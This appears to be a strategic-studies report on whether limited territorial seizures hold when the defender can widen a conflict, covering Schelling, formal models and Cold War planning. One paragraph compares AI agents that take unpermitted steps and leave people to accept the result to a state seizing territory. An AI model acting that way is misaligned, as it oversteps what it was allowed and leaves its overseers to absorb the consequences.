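# Whether a limited fait accompli holds when the adversary can widen a conflict

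## What a limited fait accompli is and how an adversary can reply

A fait accompli is a limited gain that one side takes without the other's consent, hoping the other will accept the loss rather than escalate. Between states, the gain is usually territory. Russia took Crimea from Ukraine this way in 2014, and Argentina tried it with the Falkland Islands in 1982. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have persisted, according to *Dan Altman* (2026), the Dickey Center's notice of the political scientist's book *Taking Territory*. In this report, the challenger is the side that takes something, and the defender is the adversary that must decide how to reply.

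In a limited fait accompli, the challenger seizes something small so quickly that, by the time the defender can organise resistance, fighting back looks too damaging to be worthwhile. The challenger assumes that any fight will take place where the seizure happened. Many defenders can respond elsewhere, because they have a stronger navy in another ocean, control a market the challenger needs, or have allies who would join in. Such responses can harm the challenger far more than it planned for, but sinking ships in a distant sea does not by itself remove its troops from the territory it seized.

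### Taking, threatening and conquering

Most later work starts from a distinction that the American economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), between seizing something and getting its owner to hand it over. Brute force means taking something by defeating or disabling the defender. It needs no cooperation from the other side, and Schelling remarked that it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Compellence, a word Schelling proposed in the book's second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, means using threats to make an adversary change what it is doing or give something up. Compellence depends on the adversary's decision, so the adversary has to understand the demand and believe that complying will end the pain.

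Altman treats the fait accompli as a separate strategy from brute force and compellence, and explains the difference with the example of an armed robber who wants a wallet. The robber uses brute force if he shoots the victim and takes the wallet from the body, and compellence if he points the gun and demands the wallet. In a fait accompli, he snatches the wallet and leaves, betting that the victim will not think it worth a fight with an armed stranger.

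Someone whose wallet is snatched has lost only the wallet and has agreed to nothing. Similarly, after a fait accompli the defender keeps nearly all its strength and still has to decide how to respond. By contrast, a state that has suffered brute force may have no army left to reply with, and a state that has yielded to a threat has already made its decision. The defender's options elsewhere therefore matter much more after a fait accompli than after a conquest.

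Real seizures mix the categories. A challenger may have to overpower a small garrison, and will often warn the defender against trying to retake the ground. *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* (Jackson 2016) classifies the tactic as gradual or decisive, and as coercive or non-coercive. Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 counts as decisive and non-coercive, so a fait accompli need not involve troops crossing a border. The example also shows how a challenger can misjudge the response, since Jackson notes that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, probably did not mean to provoke an Israeli invasion.

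### Why the aim has to be small

A limited fait accompli depends on taking something the defender values too little to fight for. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) describes a defender who dislikes the change but, after soberly weighing what it would take to undo it, would rather let it stand. The outcome depends on the defender's own assessment, which a challenger can badly misjudge. An uninhabited rock, for example, may matter to the defender for reasons no outsider would guess from a map.

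The defender also has to consider whether the challenger will try to take more. Schelling argued that commitments are interdependent, because a challenger who takes one place unopposed learns something about how much resistance to expect elsewhere. The challenger therefore needs to convince the defender that it will stop. A promise alone is weak evidence of that, but an operation that visibly could not go further, because of where it halts or how few troops it uses, is better evidence.

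Salami tactics, which are repeated small faits accomplis each too minor to provoke a major reply, exploit the same weakness over time. The name goes back at least to the late 1940s, when the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted of cutting off domestic rivals slice by slice. Schelling's example was a child who is told to stay out of the water, dangles bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades, until the parents are calling out not to swim too far. A defender who suspects salami tactics may sensibly accept greater losses to resist a slice than the slice is worth, so a wide reply to a small seizure is less irrational than it first looks.

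### How the burden of starting a fight changes hands

Once the challenger has seized the territory, it can wait, and the defender has to make the next dangerous move. Schelling compared deterrence to parking a car across a road, so that anyone who wants the road clear must choose whether to collide. Troops who are ashore and dug in leave the defender with the same choice.

When both sides dread a war, Schelling argued, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges matters to suit itself and leaves the other with the "last clear chance" to turn away. He borrowed the term from accident law, where the party who could still have avoided a collision when the other no longer could is held responsible. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, whom Maass quotes, wrote that "the former defender is now the potential challenger."

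The defender's new task is also harder in kind. Getting a challenger to leave an occupied place is close to compellence, and Schelling listed what compellence requires and deterrence mostly does not:

- A deadline. "Do not cross this line" can stand for ever, but "leave" means little until someone says by when.
- A destination. An order to go back raises the question of how far.
- An assurance that the pressure will stop once the challenger complies, and that no further demand will follow.
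- Some way for the challenger to bear the embarrassment, since a withdrawal under threat looks like submission in a way that merely staying at home does not.

A defender would therefore much rather prevent the seizure. Deterrence by denial means convincing the challenger that the attempt would fail, for example by stationing a garrison strong enough to repel a landing. Deterrence by punishment means convincing it that it would lose more than it gained even if the attempt succeeded, for example by threatening its shipping. A tripwire is a small force with little chance of winning locally, placed where an attack would have to hit it so that its owner is more likely to fight. Schelling wrote of the few thousand Western troops in Cold War Berlin that what they could do was die, in a way that guaranteed the matter would not end there.

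### The defender's four replies

If deterrence fails, the defender can do four things.

- Accept. The defender leaves the challenger in control. It may protest and refuse to recognise the change, but it does nothing that could plausibly undo it.
- Reverse locally. The defender tries to take the thing back in the place where the challenger seized it.
- Widen. The defender extends the conflict to new places, targets or parties. Strategists call this horizontal escalation.
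- Escalate vertically. The defender raises the intensity of the conflict through more force, heavier weapons or more sensitive targets.

Governments combine these replies. A defender may accept the loss on the ground and punish the challenger elsewhere, or attack a distant base to draw forces away before counter-attacking locally.

Writers also define widening differently. Fitzsimmons (2019), in *Horizontal Escalation*, defined it by geography, as threats to expand a conflict to other regions. HCSS, a strategic-studies institute in The Hague, described moves off the usual escalation ladder into other places, times and domains. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, went further and included "broadening the quarrel" to unrelated matters. As pure speculation, Colas gave the example of the United States cutting visas for Chinese students in response to Chinese expansion in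 the South China Sea. This would be a mild form of widening on the definition above, because it reaches new targets, though without violence.

A single act can also both widen a conflict and escalate it vertically. Bombing an airfield in the challenger's homeland spreads the fighting to a new place and hits a more sensitive target. Schelling observed that Americans would not regard an attack on an aircraft carrier at sea as equal to an attack on a base in California, even if bombers from both had flown the same missions. So even if the defender means only to widen the conflict, the challenger may see a jump in intensity and respond to that.

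### What widening offers, and the doubts about it

Widening the conflict appeals to a defender because a challenger usually strikes where it is locally strong, and the defender would prefer to fight where the challenger is weak. A commentary in The Japan Times (2019) on American plans against China and Russia described horizontal escalation as a way to hit an adversary's weaknesses outside the original theatre without meeting its main forces head-on, but concluded that it probably would not work.

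By widening the conflict, the defender can at least return to the challenger some of the burden that the seizure imposed. Schelling uses a blockade as an example of pressure that leaves the next decision to the other side. Once the blockading ships are in position, approaching merchant ships must choose whether to test them. The defender still has to make the first move in widening the conflict, but it can choose one that leaves the challenger with the last clear chance to avoid a clash.

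Schelling also explained why replies tend to stay close to the original dispute. Suppose the Soviet Union had wanted Pan American Airways to stop flying the air corridor to Berlin. It could have harassed the airline's planes in the corridor, where the harassment itself would have shown what the demand was and where it stopped. It could also have harassed them over the Pacific and announced that the trouble would end when the Berlin flights did. The airline would then have had only the announcement to go on, and might well have wondered what else the Soviets would demand before stopping. Schelling called this link between a reply and the original dispute "connectedness". An adversary whose reply lacks it has to explain the demand and its limits in words, and those words have to be credible when neither side trusts the other.

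Maass raised a related doubt about defenders that give up the local contest and strike the challenger elsewhere. They may offset the loss in the larger rivalry, but they may also escalate the conflict without a clear way to recover what they lost. In Schelling's account, reprisals cannot undo a fait accompli, but they can leave the challenger with a net loss and discourage a repetition. These objections apply most strongly when the defender widens the conflict only to punish the challenger, and less when it seizes something it can trade for what it lost.

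How far a defender can take these replies depends partly on escalation dominance, which means being better placed than the adversary at every higher level of a conflict. A defender that has it can widen the conflict knowing that further escalation would also favour it. A defender without it can still put pressure on the adversary by creating a danger that neither side fully controls. In Schelling's example, a rower who threatens to drown both people in a boat is not believable, but if the rower starts rocking the boat, the other person may give way to end the danger they share.

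### Ability and willingness

A defender that can widen a conflict may choose not to. Its ability to do so depends on ships, bases, money and geography, and outsiders can estimate it fairly well. Its willingness depends on how much it values what it lost, what it fears will follow if it gives way, and what the challenger could do in return. The challenger tries to influence the last of these. As Maass pointed out, it has good reason to keep several means of counter-retaliation ready and to threaten things the defender values highly.

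Schelling complained that military planners traditionally study an enemy's capabilities, when deterrence is about intentions. Intentions matter especially here, because a challenger deciding whether to seize an island can count the defender's ships but has to guess at the defender's resolve. A challenger that underestimates this resolve gets a war it did not want. If the challenger guesses correctly, the fleet may stay in port throughout, and an observer could wrongly conclude that it had no influence, when it might be the reason the challenger took one island and left the neighbouring one alone.

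### What it means for a seizure to hold

A seizure holds if, when the immediate crisis or war ends, the challenger still controls what it took, even if it loses control later.

In a hypothetical case, a challenger lands on an island in March, the defender closes a strait to the challenger's tankers in April, and in June the two sides sign a settlement that returns the island. The seizure did not hold, even though no one retook the island by force. If the settlement instead leaves the island with the challenger, the seizure counts as having held, even if the defender wins the island back in a new war twelve years later.

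Whether a seizure counts as a success can depend on when it is judged. Nearly every surprise seizure would count as a success after a week, since the defender has hardly had time to act. A judgment made fifty years later would attribute the effects of revolutions and unrelated wars to the seizure. The end of the immediate conflict is a compromise, but it works somewhat less well when the conflict widens, because a wider war may last longer and end on terms that have little to do with the island.

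A challenger can keep the island but lose its own trade, fleet or government. The seizure has still held by this measure, which covers only control of the island and not whether taking it was worthwhile.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Formal models treat the challenger and the defender as players who each choose the option that benefits them most. These models can show which conditions would make acceptance the better choice, but not how often those conditions occur. Planning studies and war games examine particular options in more detail, including which ports or ships would be involved and at what risk, but war-game players know that nobody will die.

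Statistics on past seizures can give more direct evidence of how often they last and what tends to accompany success. Altman's data include 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, according to the New Books Network's *Dan Altman, "Taking Territory"*. But such data are biased because challengers choose their targets. A government that expected a wide and painful reply may never have moved, so it would not appear in a list of attempts. Historical case studies can sometimes show whether a defender considered widening the conflict and why it decided as it did, but they cover few events, and the motives are often disputed.

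AI agents are AI models that act through tools such as code, accounts or messages. An agent that takes a narrow step without permission, and leaves people to deal with the result, roughly resembles a challenger. The evidence on agents comes from experiments, which can show what models do in a given set-up, and from incidents, which show what agents have done in working systems. It is harder to establish whether an agent is betting on acceptance, as a government does, because it could take the same action by mistaking what its instructions allowed.

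## Formal models of the choice to accept, reverse or widen

A formal model of a crisis specifies the moves open to each side and the payoffs from each possible outcome. Modellers then work out what each side would do if it always chose the larger payoff. They usually work backwards, starting with the last decision, which after a seizure is the defender's reply, and then finding what a challenger would do if it foresaw that reply. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choices.

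Most published models treat the defender's retaliation as a single option, without distinguishing a counter-attack on a captured island from an embargo or a strike on a distant base. They still help explain why a challenger would seize something instead of negotiating for it, and why a defender would accept the loss.

### Why a challenger seizes what it could negotiate for

The political scientist Ahmer Tarar modelled the challenger's decision in *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016). In the model, two states dispute something divisible, such as a stretch of border, and the defender holds it at the start. The challenger can negotiate, go to war or seize a part. If it seizes a part, it loses some troops and reputation, though less than it would in a war. The balance of power between the two states stays fixed.

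It is not obvious why a challenger would seize territory instead of bargaining for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the territory is worth 100, the defender would go to war over any loss above 30, and the challenger loses 5 by seizing any of it. The challenger can take 30 without starting a war, which leaves it 25 ahead. If the defender offers 25 in advance, the challenger does as well by accepting as by seizing, and the defender gives up 25 instead of 30. So if both sides know all the numbers, they should strike a bargain. Tarar found two reasons why they might not.

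One reason seizures happen is that the defender may not know what a seizure would cost the challenger. Suppose a seizure would gain the challenger 30 and cost it either 5 or 20. A high-cost challenger would settle for 10, while a low-cost challenger would insist on 25. If the defender offers 25, it avoids a seizure for certain but may concede more than it needs to. If it offers 10, it concedes 15 less to a high-cost challenger, but a low-cost challenger will refuse and take the 30. The smaller offer is better on average whenever the defender thinks the chance of a high cost is above one in four. A seizure then happens if the defender offers 10 and the challenger's cost is low. The challenger cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because a high-cost challenger would announce the same thing.

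A challenger can also gain an advantage by moving before the defender prepares. If it opens talks, it reveals what it wants and gives the defender time to send a garrison. Both sides might prefer a deal in which the defender left the place unguarded while they talked, but the defender cannot make that promise binding. Jackson, in War on the Rocks, called this a commitment problem, in which the challenger does not trust the defender to refrain from preparing. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, traced the general argument to the earlier war theorists James Fearon and Robert Powell. An advantage in striking first works like a large and sudden shift in power, because a side that does not use it gives the opponent the advantage.

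According to *Salami Tactics*, Tarar found that uncertainty can lead a state to make a seizure instead of accepting an ultimatum or going to war, and that the advantage of surprise can lead it to skip bargaining altogether.

Tarar did not separately model how a defender's ability to widen the conflict affects this logic. Surprise prevents the defender from garrisoning the island in time, but it has little effect on the defender's fleet in another ocean. If good options elsewhere lowered the loss over which the defender would fight from 30 to 12, the challenger could safely take only 12. A low-cost challenger would still gain 7 from the seizure, while a high-cost challenger would lose by it. In this example, the ability to widen the conflict reduces how much a challenger can take but deters only high-cost challengers from taking anything.

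### When the defender lets it stand

Richard Maass's model in *Salami Tactics* leaves out bargaining and concentrates on the seizure and the reply. In the first stage a state decides whether to pay the cost of a fait accompli. If it does, it gains influence at its rival's expense and may hope for later gains. In the second stage the rival chooses between accepting and retaliating. Acceptance means losing the influence and risking further losses. Retaliation costs the rival something, punishes the state, and has some chance of reversing the seizure. The rival accepts when:

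cost of retaliating > chance of reversal × (influence lost + further losses feared)

The state, looking ahead to this, should go ahead when:

chance the gain survives × (influence gained + later gains hoped for) > cost of seizing + chance of retaliation × punishment

In Maass's model, the gain survives unless the rival retaliates and the retaliation works. Maass expressed these two requirements as inequalities and derived from them five conditions that make salami tactics attractive. Maass illustrated the conditions with the American acquisition of Florida from Spain in the 1810s and Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine.

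- **Retaliation would cost the rival a lot.** Spain was struggling to hold an empire in revolt. In December 1818 the American Secretary of State, John Quincy Adams, threatened to recognise the Latin American republics, which Spain dreaded.
- **Reversal is unlikely.** By 1818 General Andrew Jackson had taken every Spanish fort in Florida except St. Augustine.
- **The seizure is cheap.** President James Madison began in West Florida by sending one agent to encourage a revolt.
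- **The rival has little fear of further losses.** Washington blamed renegades for the incursions and offered Spain a firm boundary with Spanish Mexico.
- **The state expects more gains to follow.** The United States renounced Texas in 1819, and six years later Adams was asking an envoy to raise the question of moving the border.

The last two conditions are in tension, because a state that hopes for more has to hide that hope, and each further slice it takes makes the pretence less convincing. Maass chose both cases because they fitted the model's assumptions, so they show how the conditions can operate but are weak evidence about how often they decide the outcome.

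The model's second result, which matters more for widening, is that a state may go ahead even when it fully expects punishment, if reversal is unlikely and the gain exceeds the combined losses from the seizure and the punishment. Maass used this to explain the seizure of Crimea. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, probably expected sanctions in 2014, but he secured the naval base at Sevastopol, obstructed Ukraine's path to NATO and gained roughly 20 points in his approval rating. By the end of 2015 Russia's prime minister put the cost of sanctions at more than $100 billion, but oil still sold for about $100 a barrel into August 2014, and Putin probably expected something milder.

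The acceptance condition also shows why Maass doubted that retaliation elsewhere could recover a loss. Punishment lowers the state's payoff without raising the rival's, so the rival gains from retaliating only if doing so reverses the seizure. Even its fear of further losses goes away only then. If reversal were impossible, a rational rival in this model would not impose even a sanction that did it little harm. Yet Western governments punished Russia when they had little prospect of restoring Crimea to Ukraine. They may have thought a small chance of reversal justified the modest harm to themselves, or they may have valued something the model omits, such as discouraging the next seizure.

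Maass is more favourable to wider punishments when they are threatened before a seizure than when they are carried out after one. He recommended that governments prepare diverse punishments beyond the place at risk, including "reciprocal faits accomplis targeting other unconnected interests." Threatening a punishment lowers what the challenger expects to gain, and the defender loses little if the threat works. Once the challenger has moved, the defender has to bear the losses that come with carrying out the punishment.

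### A worked example of accepting, reversing and widening

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published model. They separate the two forms of retaliation that Maass combined. Accepting the loss scores zero, and every other response scores by how much better or worse it leaves the defender than accepting would.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of what the defender lost | 10 |
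| F | Further losses it fears if it gives way | 5 |
| p | Chance that a local reversal succeeds | 0.3 |
| c | Cost of attempting a local reversal | 8 |
| q | Chance that widening gets the thing back and removes the further threat | 0.6 |
| w | Cost of widening, including the challenger's expected retaliation | 4 |
| r | Chance that widening leads to a general war | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| L | Loss in a general war | 100 |

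A local reversal is worth p(V + F) − c = 0.3 × 15 − 8 = −3.5, so the defender would do better to accept. This is Maass's acceptance condition in different notation, with the cost of 8 exceeding the expected recovery of 4.5. The attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded about 53%.

Widening is worth q(V + F) − w − rL. Without the risk of general war, this is 9 − 4 = +5. A 2% risk of general war reduces the value by 2, to +3. A 10% risk reduces it by 10, to −5, which is lower than the expected value of the local counter-attack. At a 5% risk, the value of widening is zero.

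The fear of further losses affects the defender's choice more than its size suggests. If the defender believed that the challenger would stop, F would be zero. Widening would then be worth only +2 before counting the danger of general war, and a 2% risk of that war would cancel the gain. A challenger that can credibly promise restraint therefore more than halves the risk the defender will accept.

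The value of q depends on how the defender widens. A defender that seizes something it can trade, or blocks a route the challenger cannot do without, might reasonably hope for a q of 0.6. A raid that merely hurts the challenger might have a q of 0.2, and would then be worth −1 even with no danger of general war. Maass, who doubts retaliation elsewhere, is in effect claiming that q is usually low. Schelling's point about connectedness also applies to q, since a challenger that cannot tell what would end the pressure has less reason to give way.

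The challenger can make widening unattractive without defending the island any better. If it answers an embargo with its own, w rises. If it can also strike the defender's bases or allies, w rises further, and so does r, because each exchange could start a general war. Raising w from 4 to 7 and r from 0.02 to 0.04 turns the defender's +3 into −2. Russia tried something similar in 2014, when it embargoed European farm products and hinted that it could also disrupt energy supplies and the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme.

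For the challenger, suppose the seizure is worth +10 if the defender accepts it and −40 if the defender answers. The challenger gains on average only if the chance of an answer is below 20%, because 0.8 × 10 equals 0.2 × 40. That chance mostly reflects the challenger's uncertainty about the defender's numbers. A challenger might think it 70% likely that the defender puts the risk of general war at 10% and will accept, and 30% likely that the defender puts it at 2% and will widen. Seizing the island is then worth 7 − 12, or −5, so the challenger should not do it, even though the defender would probably accept the seizure.

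Widening can be the right choice for the defender and still fail to recover anything, which happens four times in ten when q is 0.6. A defender that relies on the threat of widening may also overestimate how much the challenger's government minds the punishment. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means* drops the usual assumption that a state acts as a single actor, and models an embattled regime that seizes territory to improve its position against a domestic opposition. If holding the island were worth 40 to such a regime instead of 10, it would tolerate a 50% chance of a response.

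### Threats that leave something to chance

A defender would not deliberately start a general war in which it would lose 100 to avoid losing 15, and the challenger knows this. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", a danger that both sides share for as long as the challenger stays. He compared it to rocking a boat. The threat is credible only if the defender is willing to run the risk, and in the worked example it will accept a risk of up to 5%. Schelling argued that limited war also raises the risk of a larger war, and that this is one of its main consequences and sometimes its purpose.

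Both sides face the danger of general war, so the outcome depends on which will accept more risk. If the challenger would also lose 100 in a general war, it would rather keep its gain of 10 than withdraw as long as the risk stays below 10%. The defender will not create a risk above 5%, so fear of general war alone would not dislodge this challenger. Widening would have to dislodge it through the damage done short of general war. A challenger that would lose 300 in a general war would withdraw at a risk of a little over 3%, which the defender would be willing to create.

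Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, objected to this approach. In their view, theorists who treated all-out war as the worst outcome for everyone had made the threat of it irrational, then made it workable by assigning the decision to an impersonal force called "Nature". They complained that the theorists had never specified precisely how events would get out of control. They also pointed out that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst Cold War crises, which looked little like a competition in taking risks. That evidence is ambiguous, because leaders who feared an accidental war would also have been cautious.

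The complaint about mechanisms can be answered better now than when Schelling wrote. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) lists several routes from conventional war to accidental nuclear war. A warning system can produce a false signal that commanders take seriously because they are already at war. Soldiers can misread a map or exceed their orders. Attacks on communications can weaken a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear strike and push it towards acting before it loses more. None of these requires a government to want nuclear war, and all become more likely the longer the fighting lasts.

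### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear deterrence is stable when neither side could escape destruction by striking first, so neither has a reason to start a nuclear war. According to the stability-instability paradox, which scholars usually trace to Glenn Snyder in the 1960s, this stability may make small conflicts safer to start. A challenger can seize a border district in the belief that the defender won't use nuclear weapons, since doing so would destroy both sides. Maass saw the same paradox in salami tactics, where each loss is so small that the defender's most extreme threats are hard to believe.

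The objection is that the paradox assumes a small war will not become nuclear. If accidents can make it nuclear, starting the small war is dangerous and the challenger should hesitate. Even if both sides are deterred from a deliberate first strike, a false alarm during a conventional campaign could still lead to a nuclear launch.

In the worked example, stability also helps the defender. The value of r is lower when the nuclear balance is secure, and the defender does better to widen at 2% but to accept at 10%. A stable balance may encourage the challenger to move, but it also makes a blockade or an attack on distant shipping less frightening for the defender to order. The paradox favours the challenger most clearly when the defender has no useful reply below the nuclear level. A defender with a stronger navy elsewhere may well prefer a stable balance.

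### When a limited response stays limited

Kilgour and Zagare modelled escalation as a series of deliberate choices. The challenger can leave the status quo alone or start a conflict. If it starts one, the defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate. If the defender responds in kind, the challenger can stop there or escalate. If the challenger escalates, the defender makes the final choice, which is to match the escalation or give way. Escalating means crossing a barrier that both sides recognise, and that both would consider a substantial step to cross. An attack outside the disputed area would count as escalation if both governments saw the edge of that area as such a barrier.

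Kilgour and Zagare called a threat credible if the adversary believes that the side making it would rather carry it out than give way. They called it capable if carrying it out would leave the adversary worse off than if the adversary had not moved. A defender needs credibility at two levels, the limited response and the all-out conflict, and can have one without the other. When both sides know each other's preferences and the challenger is prepared for all-out conflict, the game has the following outcomes.

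- A defender that would fight a limited war but not an all-out one concedes at once. If it responded in kind, the challenger would escalate, and it would have to back down from a worse position.
- A defender that would fight an all-out war but not a limited one also concedes. It does not want the small war, and escalating straight away would bring on the large one. Kilgour and Zagare compared this position to massive retaliation, the American policy of the 1950s that relied heavily on nuclear threats.
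- A defender prepared for both deters the challenger. The limited response would leave the challenger worse off, and the challenger could not improve matters by raising the level.

A challenger that would back down from all-out conflict does not attempt a seizure, even against a defender unwilling to fight a war at either level, because that defender could escalate at once, knowing that the challenger would give way. This makes precise the argument that a challenger's ability to retaliate protects its seizure. The defender's threat to escalate is credible against a challenger that would not escalate in response, but may not be against one that would.

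When preferences are known, limited conflict never occurs in this game, because the challenger either does nothing or takes what it wants unopposed. Limited conflict can occur only when there is uncertainty about whether the defender would respond in kind, and it is most likely in what Kilgour and Zagare called a constrained limited-response equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the challenger usually starts a conflict and the defender usually concedes. Occasionally the defender surprises the challenger with a limited response, and the challenger declines to escalate because it concludes that the defender would escalate too. Kilgour and Zagare gave the Gulf War, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Anglo-French confrontation at Fashoda in 1898 and the Korean crisis of 1950 as examples.

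A limited response holds because the defender can still threaten something worse. The result therefore implies that a defender that uses its distant options in its first reply has less left to discourage the challenger from going further. But a defender whose local position is hopeless may have no limited response to make, and may need to widen the conflict from the start.

The higher-level threat can come from a third party, which threatens to widen the war by joining it. In the Seven Weeks' War of 1866, Prussia attacked Austria because Austrian resistance could not make the war unprofitable. France's threat to defend Austria's integrity seems to have been both credible and capable, and Kilgour and Zagare thought it helped explain why Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's leader, offered generous peace terms against the advice of the general staff. In 1914 Britain's threat to defend Belgium may have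 been capable of stopping Germany, but it failed because Germany's chancellor did not believe it.

### Military power and nuclear risk

In older models of nuclear brinkmanship, the deliberate raising of a shared danger, the outcome depends on resolve, meaning how much risk each side will run, and the balance of military strength has almost no role. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off between power and risk, in which a challenger that commits more force improves its position in the fighting but also makes a nuclear disaster more likely. Powell found that the more likely the balance of resolve is to favour the defender, the less military power the challenger uses. A challenger therefore has a reason to keep an operation small, regardless of how much territory it wants.

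Powell also used the trade-off between military power and risk to state the stability-instability paradox formally. In his sense, a nuclear balance is less stable when each addition of military power brings more danger. A defender that widens the conflict faces the same trade-off. Striking airfields in the challenger's homeland might help recover an island far more than harassing its merchant ships would, but it would probably be much riskier.

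*Threading the Needle* (2025) uses this dilemma to explain when conventional threats work against nuclear-armed states. It argues that a coercing state needs, among other things, a limited conventional option that can succeed operationally without crossing the escalation thresholds the state wants to respect. This is an alternative to a threat that leaves something to chance, because it relies on the operation's success. In the terms of the worked example, the state wants a high q without a high r.

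In Schram's model, the risk of a nuclear exchange depends on how long the fighting lasts. The defender first chooses how strong a conventional force to maintain, which sets its chance of winning. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to acquiesce or fight. A war between evenly matched forces lasts longer than a one-sided war, which leaves more time for an accident. In an example with invented numbers, if the risk of a nuclear exchange is 2.4% in a war between equal forces, Schram's formula puts it at about 0.9% in a war that one side has a 90% chance of winning.

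Deterrence in this model requires the defender to be strong enough to be willing to fight, and strong enough that fighting would leave the challenger worse off than doing nothing. Each requirement sets a minimum chance of winning:

- for the defender to be willing to fight: 1 − (value of the prize to the defender ÷ its burden of war)
- for war to be unprofitable for the challenger: value of the prize to the challenger ÷ its burden of war

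The burden of war is the ongoing losses from fighting plus the nuclear hazard multiplied by the losses from a nuclear exchange. Schram's full version also multiplies the values by a constant for how quickly conventional fighting ends, which is set to one here. The defender has to meet whichever minimum is higher. The next table shows the results for a prize that both sides value equally, at either 0.4 or 0.7, when nuclear risk raises each side's burden of war from 1 to 1.25. The numbers are again invented.

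| Value of the prize | Nuclear risk | Defender willing to fight | War unprofitable for challenger | Chance of winning the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.4) | None | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Low (0.4) | Present | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| High (0.7) | None | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| High (0.7) | Present | 44% | 56% | 56% |

Nuclear risk makes deterrence easier when the prize matters a great deal to both sides, because the defender was already willing to fight and the added danger frightens the challenger. When the prize matters little to either side, nuclear risk makes deterrence harder. The defender's willingness to fight was already in doubt, and the danger gives it another reason not to. Schram's example of a high-value prize was West Germany, and he suggested that many Cold War crises outside Europe were over low-value ones.

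A limited fait accompli usually targets something the defender does not value highly, so this result suggests that nuclear danger will often help the challenger keep what it took. The inference is weaker when one side cares far more about the place than the other, because Schram found the effect of nuclear risk harder to determine in that case. His model also excludes stakes that threaten a state's existence and allows only the defender to build up its forces.

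The role of duration in Schram's model gives a reason to worry about widening, which Schram did not model. A defender that spreads a war to a second ocean may shorten it if the attack there is decisive, but may also turn a brief defeat on one island into a long contest between two navies, with more time for mistakes.

### Where the models disagree

In Powell's model, adding conventional forces always increases the risk of escalation, so a state that fears escalation should hold back. In Schram's model, an overwhelming force can reduce that risk by ending the fighting sooner. The results differ because Powell let the defender adjust the nuclear danger directly without changing its chance of winning the conventional war, whereas Schram made both depend on the size of the force. Schram argued that Powell's model fits the restraint of the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, and that his own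 fits the Soviet Union's rapid suppression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956. A challenger could try to follow both models by seizing something small with far more force than the place could resist. The defender would then struggle to fight there, and a wider war would be more likely to last than a local one.

The models also differ on whether war or seizure can happen when both sides have full information. Tarar's challenger has no reason to seize if the defender can satisfy it with concessions and surprise gives no advantage. Maass's state seizes whenever it expects to gain, because the rival has no chance to make an offer first. Kilgour and Zagare rule out limited conflict under full information because they assume that retaliation always leaves the challenger worse off than the status quo. Schram allows war because the challenger may value the prize so highly that it would rather fight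 than go without it. Whether a defender's distant options can deter therefore depends heavily on which of these challengers it faces. A large enough threat can deter a challenger that hopes to avoid retaliation, but one that would accept a war to get the island may not be deterred by any threat the defender is willing to carry out.

Maass and Schelling also differ on what retaliation achieves when it fails to reverse the seizure. In Maass's account it achieves nothing, and the rival fears further losses as much as before. Schelling thought that a reprisal could still discourage a repetition. If he was right, the worked example understates the value of widening, because it credits the defender with preventing further losses only when widening succeeds. Counting the whole of F when widening fails as well would add 0.4 × 5, or 2 points, and raise the tolerable risk of general war from 5% to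 7%. That increase depends on an assumption about reputation that none of these models can test.

*Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (2026) is the only one of the models that treats separate theatres explicitly. It represents escalation as a game in which each side may climb only certain numbers of steps at a time. With several theatres, it combines the positions in all of them to work out which side is forced to act. A move in one theatre can therefore change which side must act overall, which is close to Schelling's concern with the last clear chance. Because the model leaves out payoffs by design, including the value of what is at stake, it can help identify who must move next after a conflict widens, but not whether widening it was worthwhile. Its theory of several theatres is also incomplete for games in which whoever takes the last step loses.

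## Planning studies and war games on widening a war

In the last section's worked example, widening had a 60% chance of recovering what the defender had lost, with a few per cent risk of general war. To apply this, a military planner has to find bases, ships or territory that the challenger would give something up to protect, and that the defender could attack without starting a much larger war. American officials looked for such targets in 1980, when they feared a Soviet invasion of Iran. Analysts looked again after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, this time for ways to respond if Russia seized territory in the Baltic states. Neither group found a target that clearly met both conditions.

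### The search for targets in 1980

Writers often trace the distinction between vertical and horizontal escalation to *On Escalation* (1965), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. According to Fitzsimmons, senior American officials began to consider widening a war as a main tool of strategy only after the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

U.S. officials turned to widening the war because they could not defend Iran. Defense Secretary Harold Brown admitted this in August 1980 to the Special Coordination Committee, a group of President Jimmy Carter's senior officials. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*, the United States could put one and a third divisions into Iran within 30 days, where they would face 16 to 20 Soviet divisions.

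Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, concluded that the United States needed a "horizontal escalation capability" because it had no meaningful vertical one. According to Ames's *Memorandum From the National Intelligence Officer for Near East and South Asia*, the actions he had in mind were closing the Black and Baltic seas, blockading Murmansk and Vladivostok, challenging the Soviet fleet at sea, and putting pressure on Soviet partners such as Cuba, Angola and South Yemen. Secretary of State Edmund Muskie replied that this sounded like World War III. Ames's note also includes the admission that the Soviet Union had no outlying interest as exposed as the Persian Gulf was for the West.

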